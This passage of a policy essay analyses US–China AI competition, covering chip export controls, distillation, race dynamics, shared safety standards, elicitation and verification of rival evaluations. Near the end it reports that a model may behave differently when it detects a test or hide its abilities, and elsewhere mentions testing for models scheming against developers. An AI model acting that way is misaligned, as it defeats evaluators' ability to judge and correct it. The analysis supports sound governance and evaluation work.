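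The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule affects large customers but not small ones. A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. That would help it serve users but do little for training a large model, because data centres that share a workload count as one.

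The rule stops short of a ban. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. Washington also loosened its chip controls in January, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made H200-class chips eligible for sale to China case by case, with a cap on volume. Trump told Fox News in November that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

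The November rule also affects America's partners. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American companies. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need licences unless the parties have prior approval. Chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the statuses that make manufacturing easier, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Singapore, the Emirates and Israel had just signed the San Francisco Declaration. The rule may be justified, since BIS sees a high risk that chips sent to the five newly listed countries will end up in China, but it makes membership of the coalition look less valuable.

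The legal basis for stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover selling computing power as a service, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it authority over such services. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered renting. If a court disagreed, or if the administration changed the rule after the comment period ends in January 2027, Chinese companies could resume renting.

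Smuggling is harder to measure than renting because smugglers do not report their sales. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and allegations that chips went to China. Even if the allegations are true, one case does not show how many chips get through.

Early signs suggest that tighter enforcement is having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. The Zhipu report appeared about a week after the rule took effect, so earlier tightening probably contributed more to the delay. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. If that works, the controls will have widened the gap for a few years and then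 become much less effective. Bloomberg Intelligence doubts that the restrictions are useful, partly because Chinese companies are adapting to domestic hardware.

### Copying and open models

Chip controls cannot widen the gap much if Chinese companies can copy American models. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency and two other US agencies formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of running "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless", as Lim and Kok report.

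Officials who believe that Chinese AI companies progress mainly by distilling American models have less reason to fear that a pause would erase the American lead. A company cannot distil a model that does not yet exist, and it cannot easily distil one that the developer keeps to itself. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, a pause in American releases would slow China too, and American companies could pause for longer than the seven-month gap suggests. If the accusations of distillation are exaggerated and Chinese companies mostly make their own advances, each month of an American pause would shorten the lead by about a month.

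American companies are now making their models harder to copy. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and companies hide more of the reasoning their models produce before answering, because that reasoning is especially useful for training a copy. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this. These defences and the chip rules arrived in the same few months, so it is difficult to tell which is widening the gap.

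Open-weight models limit how much a lead in AI can improve safety. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, and many of them are Chinese. García-Herrero (2026) argues in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* that governments can count and stop chips but cannot contain what models can do, because capability spreads through open weights and distillation. If an American model learned to find flaws in the software that runs power stations, a model that anyone could download might do the same within a few months.

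A lead still has some value against that danger, because the American company could use the four months to find the flaws and help the power stations repair them before the open model appeared. But this works only if somebody does the repairs in time, and it does little against dangers that have no quick repair, such as help with making a pathogen. The race model does not include misuse, so its Δ/*e* measures only how careful the leader can be with its own system.

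### How Beijing has responded

Beijing rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. The Chinese side called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and Global Times described it as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony", according to the technology writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The rejection is weak evidence that China would refuse every kind of slowdown. Amodei had tied his proposal to tighter limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and to measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A Chinese government that privately wanted slower progress would still have had reason to reject that package. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group,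 an American advisory firm, told them that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. However, the published accounts of Beijing's reply include no offer to slow down on different terms.

China can also retaliate by restricting mineral exports. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Both governments then shelved these measures under a truce that now runs to 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China also suspended a separate ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the new chip rule came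 out.

China refines most of the world's strategic minerals, so its threat to cut off exports is serious. A long cut-off would make American chips and electronics scarcer and more expensive, narrowing the gap that the controls are meant to widen. It would also hurt Chinese exporters, and Beijing has so far preferred to threaten one rather than impose it. That could change if Congress passes the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit calls "a pretty big red line".

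It is less clear that the controls have made China more hostile. Two days after the new rule came out, Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, a welcome he had given no other leader. García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. If that is right, pressure has made Chinese leaders keener to talk. By contrast, Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety have probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because Beijing sees a fight inside the US government and does not know whom to talk to.

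A warm welcome is weak evidence about *e*, however, because enmity in the model is a judgement about how bad the world would be if the other side won. Chinese leaders could be friendly to Trump and still believe that the United States would use a decisive lead to keep China weak for good. American statements, including Helberg's promise of an "insurmountable" advantage, give them some grounds for this belief. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and advocates of the lead have not answered him well. A country that expected to lose permanently would have little reason to hold back on safety grounds, and it might consider sabotage or war, which the model does not include.

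### Have American companies used their lead?

The argument that a lead over China makes AI safer depends on someone giving up some of that lead to work on safety. American companies have led China by four months or more since at least 2023, and for most of that time they used the lead to compete with one another. Amodei writes that he became convinced only "over the last few months" that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models.

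Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all since expressed support for Amodei's proposal. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI, as Anthropic had already done. These evaluators could eventually tell the public whether companies were using their lead to test. But admitting evaluators does not by itself slow development. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 less than two months after the essay, and it led the public rankings.

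That release does not prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to align and safeguard models and to let outsiders confirm that this has been done, and he does not ask companies to stop training. Anthropic had already held back Claude Mythos from public release in April. It may also have tested Fable 5.2 for longer because of its concern about pacing, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how long it would otherwise have taken. For now, the evidence that American companies use their lead to make AI safer consists mostly of statements.

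Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it added "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei also wrote that American companies could slow down only by the amount of their lead, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. A seven-month lead is too short to provide an extra year, so either the lead has to grow considerably, or Chinese progress has to slow along with American progress, by agreement or because it depends on copying.

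Amodei's answer is to enlarge the lead first. He allows three to five years for that, but he fears a dangerous swarm of AI agents within six to twelve months. If both estimates are right, most of the extra lead would arrive after companies most needed it. The restrictions would still help later. A supporter could fairly call this timing a reason to start sooner, but it is also a reason to seek an agreement with China in the meantime.

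Competition among Chinese companies may affect AI safety as much as hostility between governments does. Bloomberg Intelligence counted more than 1,100 large language models in the Chinese market and described a brutal price war among their makers. A price war gives companies reasons to cut testing, and no change in American policy would remove those reasons.

### The race as an argument against rules

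A lead could also fail to improve safety because politicians treat the race as a reason not to regulate. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to stay ahead. His clearest example is a 2025 proposal for a ten-year ban on AI regulation by American states. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed it, but it did not become law.

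OpenAI used similar language in its 2025 advice to the White House on AI policy, warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". After Amodei's essay, Leavy (2026) made a stronger form of the argument in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorsing Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins and treating a slowdown as a concession to Beijing.

Abiri argues that this reasoning assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that racing without rules improves national security. He attacks the first assumption by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. This is the weakest part of his case, because those percentages are differences in test scores. Measured in time, the gap has never fallen below four months on Epoch AI's index. He is more persuasive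 on the third. If an American company releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, the danger to Americans does not depend on whether the company is ahead of China.

Abiri also observes that environmental rules did not destroy the car industry, and that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors. Both may be true, but a safety test can still delay a model by a month. A government that wants safer AI should be willing to accept that delay, and pretending that it doesn't exist makes the case for testing easier to dismiss.

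Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, explains why a longer lead might never make Washington comfortable. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it would have room to slow down, but nobody could say how far ahead would be enough. Amodei's answer is that the lead should be "as large as possible". Because that target has no end point, a government could never declare it met and start regulating.

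Qian also thinks that many Americans underestimate the lead they already have, because they mistake China's strengths in other areas for strengths in frontier AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips and memory needed to turn that power into computing. Researchers who return to China attract attention, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Some of these strengths matter for selling AI or using it, but they would do little to help China overtake the United States during a pause of several months.

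In the race model, a leader chooses its safety level based on the gap it perceives. Suppose the true gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, so the leader could hold a safety level of 0.25. If it believes the gap is only 0.1, it will choose 0.125. Correcting the mistake would double the safety level without any new chip controls. If American officials believe China is closer than it is, alarm about China may therefore cancel some of the benefit of the controls it helps to justify.

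The race argument does not always succeed, as the failure of the ten-year moratorium shows, and worries about China can also support safety measures. An official who wants to stop China from stealing models has reason to demand better security from American companies, which would also make it harder for criminals to steal the models. But better security does not make a model behave well, and people have mostly used the race argument to oppose rules that would.

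### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence would be how long companies test their models before release. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the number of weeks for each model and whether the results ever delayed a release. If the American lead grew from seven months to twelve and testing times did not change, the longer lead would not be making AI safer. If testing times grew too, Amodei's argument would look much stronger.

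The best way to test the claim that exclusion intensifies the race is to compare Chinese companies. Zhipu has reportedly lost access to chips, while DeepSeek is moving to domestic ones, so the November rule may affect them differently. If the companies that lost the most computing power also cut their safety testing or published less about it, the controls would be making Chinese AI more dangerous. If they only released weaker models later, the controls would be widening the gap with little harm to safety. Comparing the months before and after the rule would be less informative, because American defences against copying changed at about the same time.

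Washington could test its own position by saying how large a lead over China it would need before accepting limits on the most dangerous kinds of AI research. It could, for example, agree to limits once independent measures had put the lead above twelve months for half a year. If officials refused to name any sufficient lead, that would suggest they valued the lead for reasons other than safety. Naming one might also reassure Beijing slightly, since it would present the lead as having a purpose other than holding China back.

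The United States could make Beijing's position easier to judge by proposing a slowdown without new restrictions. Both countries would limit the use of AI to improve AI without human supervision, and existing chip controls would stay outside the talks. China would gain from this if its leaders fear losing control of AI as much as Xi says, though it might ask how anyone would check that American companies were complying. If China refused even to discuss the offer, that would be much better evidence that it does not want to slow down than the "Cold War playbook" remark is.

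## Can rival blocs share safety standards?

A joint limit on the most dangerous AI research would work only if both governments could tell when a model had reached the limit, and for that they would need a shared safety standard. Agreed principles cannot replace one. The ministers at Chapel Hill favoured voluntary, industry-led standards but did not write any, so an American and a Chinese company could both follow the ministers' text and test their models in completely different ways, or not at all.

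### The parts of a standard

A standard for a dangerous ability has six parts. The examples in this table are invented and concern a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Which harm the standard is about | Breaking into a grid's control systems |
| Test | The tasks that evaluators set | 100 simulated break-ins |
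| Elicitation | How hard evaluators try to bring out the model's full ability | Prompts, tools, number of attempts |
| Threshold | The score at which something has to happen | Success on half the tasks |
| Reporting duty | Who tells whom, and when | The developer tells a regulator before release |
| Recognition | Whose results count | Brazil accepts a Japanese institute's result |

Elicitation can matter more than the thresholds politicians tend to argue about. In another invented example, two institutes run the same 100 tasks on the same model, and both follow a rule that a developer may release a model only if it solves fewer than 50 per cent of them. The first institute uses a plain prompt and allows one attempt per task, and the model passes with a score of 40 per cent. The second improves the prompt, allows two attempts and counts a task as solved if either works, which raises the score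 to 65 per cent, so the model fails.

The second attempt could explain nearly all of the difference. If the model had a 40 per cent chance at every task and the attempts were independent, it would fail both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and so solve 64 per cent of the tasks. But models tend to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly, so the second attempt would add less, and the better prompt would have to explain more of the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 100 tasks each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

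Neither institute has made a mistake. A company that wants a model for routine work should care how often it succeeds on the first try. A government worried about attackers should prefer the second institute's method, because an attacker can try again. But if the two countries had agreed to recognise each other's results, the developer could use its 40 per cent result to sell the model in the second country.

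The American, British and Singaporean government institutes met this problem in late 2024, when they all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual questions. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the institutes' experts met every week and wrote down choices such as how random and how long the answers could be. This let them discuss how each choice had affected the results.

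The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), finished its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. The guide advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but lets them adapt prompts to each model when testing what it can do. It also recommends recording which company ran the model, how much reasoning the model did, and whether its safeguards were on.

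Evaluators who adjust their prompts until a model does well can get a misleadingly high score, because the final prompt may suit only the questions used to adjust it. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES therefore suggests adjusting prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and keeping the other 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final score.

The guide covers only two of the six parts, the test and elicitation, and only for automated tests that already exist. It leaves out AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and experiments on whether a model helps people do dangerous things. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so it sets no thresholds.

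### Who writes the standards

The United States and China already write some standards together, in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, and an American body runs its secretariat. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI by assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and correcting what goes wrong. Outside auditors can certify companies against it, and China adopted it as a national standard in 2024. Rivals can therefore share a standard about management, but this one contains no test of dangerous abilities, so an auditor could certify the developer in the example whatever score its model got. ISO standards also commonly take about three years to write, and a model may no longer be at the frontier within months.

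The government institutes work faster but without China. The ten members of NAAIMES are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025 and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the US institute and its industry consortium have also dropped the word. Kenya is the only member that also belongs to WAICO, so it could show Beijing's organisation how the institutes test models.

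The network's joint tests have become harder. One measured how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists institutes from every current member except the United States as participants. Another joint test assessed AI agents on data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Members plan to work next on common practice for testing agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

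Even close allies can lose access to each other's models. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's institute their unreleased models. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reports that Washington had reversed the request by 11 October. When a reporter asked how long the access would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). China has little chance of seeing American models before release if even Britain cannot count on it.

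China's counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese universities and laboratories formed in early 2025, partly to work with foreign institutes. The 2025 Geopolitechs commentary *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the planned WAICO would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety. WAICO has not replaced it as a technical partner because WAICO has no testing powers.

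TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, is the most influential AI standards body in China. It has set up a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed tester has added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI.

European standards have more legal force. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows an officially approved standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. For the most capable models, the EU relies for now on a voluntary code of practice. Signatories must show that others could reproduce their evaluations and that the results hold outside the test, which is stricter than anything the G20 or WAICO has produced.

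The United States prefers standards that companies write. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps by giving private standards bodies early versions, called "zero drafts". It has also restarted a group on chemical and biological security. Washington is now adding commitments by the largest developers. On 3 December 2026, according to Reuters, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. Internal controls are usually rules about how a company supervises itself, so the standards may be closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a test with a threshold.

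Neither the US nor China has put one agency in charge of testing frontier models, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but several US agencies are competing to lead it. China has a similar problem, so each government has to decide which agency will represent it before the two can compare tests.

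### Chinese and Western frameworks

Chinese and Western safety documents now name many of the same dangers. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the spread of open-source models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes its five risk levels, which are based on a system's setting, capability and scale of use. The framework is voluntary, and TC260 had published version 3.0 by late September 2026, just before Xi visited Washington.

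In 2025 the Chinese framework added a principle that people must be able to prevent loss of control over AI. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called this a "major leap", according to China Daily. Other Chinese institutions were less concerned. One large state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered loss of control unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. By September 2026 China's AI regulator was warning of both loss of control and biological risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Western companies have done more testing for early signs of loss of control. Anthropic, for example, tests whether its models scheme against their developers and whether they can do AI research by themselves.

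Western companies have gone further than Chinese companies in tying the risk of biological weapons to specific action. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon. Chinese documents mention the danger, but Chinese companies have published few thresholds that would trigger such measures. On cyberattacks, the think tank that played down loss of control found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse. American evaluations of cyber abilities are more advanced but partly secret, which makes them harder to turn into a common standard.

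China is stricter than the United States about testing before release, but mostly for different risks. Under TC260's 2024 requirements for public chatbots, a developer draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. The listed risks include political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. No American federal law requires a comparable test. The requirements include a test, a threshold and a reporting duty, so Chinese regulators know how to write and enforce a full standard, but they have not yet published a similar one for pathogens or escaped AI agents.

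Company promises are harder to rely on. Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, and the 2026 international scientific report on AI safety mentions them with approval, according to China Daily. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round, and that by 2025 none of the Chinese companies that had joined the international pledges made in Seoul had kept them. It also found patchy compliance elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do, as the racing calculation would suggest.

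For the index, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. These are the overall grades and three of the six subjects:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (China) | D- | F | C- | D- |
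| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F |

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which include safety benchmark results, but failed on risk assessment, which covers tests of dangerous abilities. That roughly matches what Chinese law requires companies to check. An earlier edition (2025) said China's binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave its companies a stronger baseline on some measures.

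The grades measure openness as well as safety, because a company that tests privately and publishes nothing will score badly. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Even so, an American company and a French company are among the three that failed, so nationality is a poor guide to how carefully a company tests.

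### What rivals can share safely

Sharing safety research with a rival can also make the rival stronger. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, reveal national secrets, or give a partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw. They judge four kinds of work against these risks, drawing on technical knowledge and past cases rather than an experiment.

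Bucknall and colleagues think written protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a format for company safety frameworks, are among the safest things to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. Research on how to verify claims is also fairly safe. Shared computing facilities are riskier because a partner can use them for other purposes. Joint evaluations are also riskier, but the paper does not advise against either. A good precedent for sharing safety technology dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapon.

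Elicitation is the difficult part. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, a technique as useful to anyone who wanted a better model as it was to evaluators. The two institutes in the invented example got different scores because they used different elicitation methods, but if one were American and the other Chinese, neither would want to share its best methods. A precise test can also give a developer a target, which is a particular worry for tests involving cyberattacks and pathogens.

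To get around this, both institutes could test the same old open-weight model with their own private methods and exchange only the scores. If one got 40 per cent and the other 65, the first would know that it was not trying hard enough. Each government could then accept the other's results only if they came from an institute that had reached a reference score. This would deal with honest differences in testing without exposing either institute's techniques. It would not catch an institute that tried hard on the old model and deliberately held back on a new one, and some methods that work on old models may fail on new ones.

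Members of the existing network already limit what they publish. UK AISI reports that the Canadian institute favours being as open as possible about methods, but would withhold data on weapons and cyberattacks and details of how to break safeguards. A US–China arrangement could use nearly the same rule.

### Research ties between the two countries

Standards also depend on experts who know one another's work. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, plus about 1.2 million other papers that cite them. They counted joint papers and citations between each pair of countries each year.

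Raw counts mislead, because large countries have more of everything. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 papers with France and Tunisia wrote only 52, but those 52 were almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's joint papers, while Italy's were about 5 per cent. So the researchers built 500 randomised networks for each year, which on average kept each country's number of partners and total output the same. They then calculated

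*z* = (observed links − expected links) / standard deviation of the expected links

and treated a research tie as significant if *z* averaged above 2 from 2017 to 2021. The United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17.

The United States and China have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number has kept growing. But it has grown more slowly than their total output would predict, and the shortfall has widened since 2000. Two other ways of calculating the expected number gave the same result. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest partner of American researchers on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

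Research ties do not follow the political blocs. India, Singapore and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration, yet over two decades their AI research moved closer to China's and away from America's. France, Italy, Canada, Japan, Israel and the Netherlands moved closer to both. Gallo and colleagues think these bridge countries can reduce the risk of fragmented rules. That is plausible, but their data measure papers, not rules. The data also end in 2021, before the main American chip controls, and cover all AI research, of which safety is a small part.

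Scientists from both countries also still summarise the evidence on AI safety together. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the first edition of an international report on the subject in 2024. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has a contributor from Concordia AI in Beijing and draws on TC260's framework. The UN's scientific panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. Such reports can help governments agree on which risks to name, but they do not set tests or thresholds.

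About 400 researchers from 34 countries went further in October 2026, asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced cyber abilities and keep a register of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) proposes the smaller step of linking the institutes' network with the UN panel. China supports the panel, so its experts could help decide what to measure without China joining the network.

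### Where separate standards do harm

Division does little damage to safety in some of the four layers of cooperation. Countries do not need identical principles, and they have good reason to keep different rules on speech, so a Chinese test for political content need not match anything in Europe. At the access layer, two countries can refuse to sell each other chips and still use the same safety tests. Countries can communicate in a crisis with little agreed text beyond a definition of an incident.

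Separate tests of dangerous abilities matter more, and whether they help or harm depends on who has to pass them. As another invented example, suppose an American test and a Chinese test each wrongly clear 30 per cent of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model gets through |
|---|---|
| One common test | 30% |
| A model must pass both tests | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
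| A model needs to pass either test | 1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51% |

Competing standards can therefore raise quality if buyers require models to pass both. Rival testers would look for each other's mistakes, and each side could learn from the other, since China has enforceable pre-release tests and Western companies have published more on extreme risks. But if developers can choose their test, competition lowers quality, because a model then has to pass only the weaker one. Mutual recognition has the same effect if the two sides don't use common elicitation methods. The tests would share some mistakes, so both the benefit and the harm would be smaller than in the table.

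An open-weight model has to meet only the rules of its developer's own country before people everywhere can download it. Chinese companies dominate open models, as Chan explains in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, and Beijing allowed the release of powerful ones such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, evidently because officials did not consider the risk unacceptable (Tech Policy Press, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). China's rule that a chatbot must refuse 95 per cent of certain questions gives little protection here, because refusal is the part of an open model that users can most easily remove through retraining. A useful standard would measure what the model can do without its safeguards.

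*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in stages, making them more open only when there is credible evidence that developers can manage the risks. Chinese companies may be moving this way. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September and limits on offensive cyber abilities in the Kimi models in October. Even if the two countries agreed on nothing else, testing open models for the same few abilities before release would close the most serious gap that separate standards create.

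Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants his country to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" on frontier AI, and plans to make this the main subject of its G20 presidency, LBC reports. A single set would avoid the either-test problem, but any mistake in it would apply everywhere, and the US government has resisted global rules. Common tests for cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control would be a more realistic aim.

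### Checking a rival's results

A shared standard is of little use if a company can lie about its score. Verification means confirming or refuting a specific claim, which is easier than investigating a system from scratch. For example, an inspector might check whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, without having to identify everything that went into the model.

A government relying on a rival's test would need to verify three claims:

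1. The evaluators tested the model that the company is now using or selling.
2. They ran the test in the way they reported.
3. The company has no more capable model that it kept out of the test.

The first claim can already be partly checked. A company can compute a short digital fingerprint of a model's parameters, which changes if any parameter is altered, and give it to both governments. An inspector with access to the company's computers can later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. For the second claim, cryptographers are developing proofs that show a computation happened as described without revealing the model, but these are still hard to use with very large systems. The third claim is the hardest to check because governments would have to track how companies use large numbers of chips, and Bucknall and colleagues describe the methods for doing so as nascent.

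Inspections could also become a form of spying. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may notice its security systems. The Open Skies Treaty handled a similar problem by allowing countries to fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors could likewise carry equipment that reports only a total. But whoever builds the equipment might hide a flaw in it that lets their own side cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it openly and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

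Even an honest test can give a false result if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. NAAIMES warns that a model may do this without showing any sign of it. Two governments could therefore verify every step of an evaluation and still be wrong about how the model will behave after release. This problem matters most for loss of control, where evaluators want to know what a model will do. It matters less for tests of ability, although a model might hide its abilities too.

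American evaluators can currently test China's open-weight models freely, but Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with closed American models, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China. A verification agreement would therefore initially require American companies to open up more than Chinese ones, and Washington would probably want something in return, such as access to models that Chinese companies have not released. Without settling those terms, the two sides could begin by testing the same open models, including American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and publishing their scores and settings side by side.
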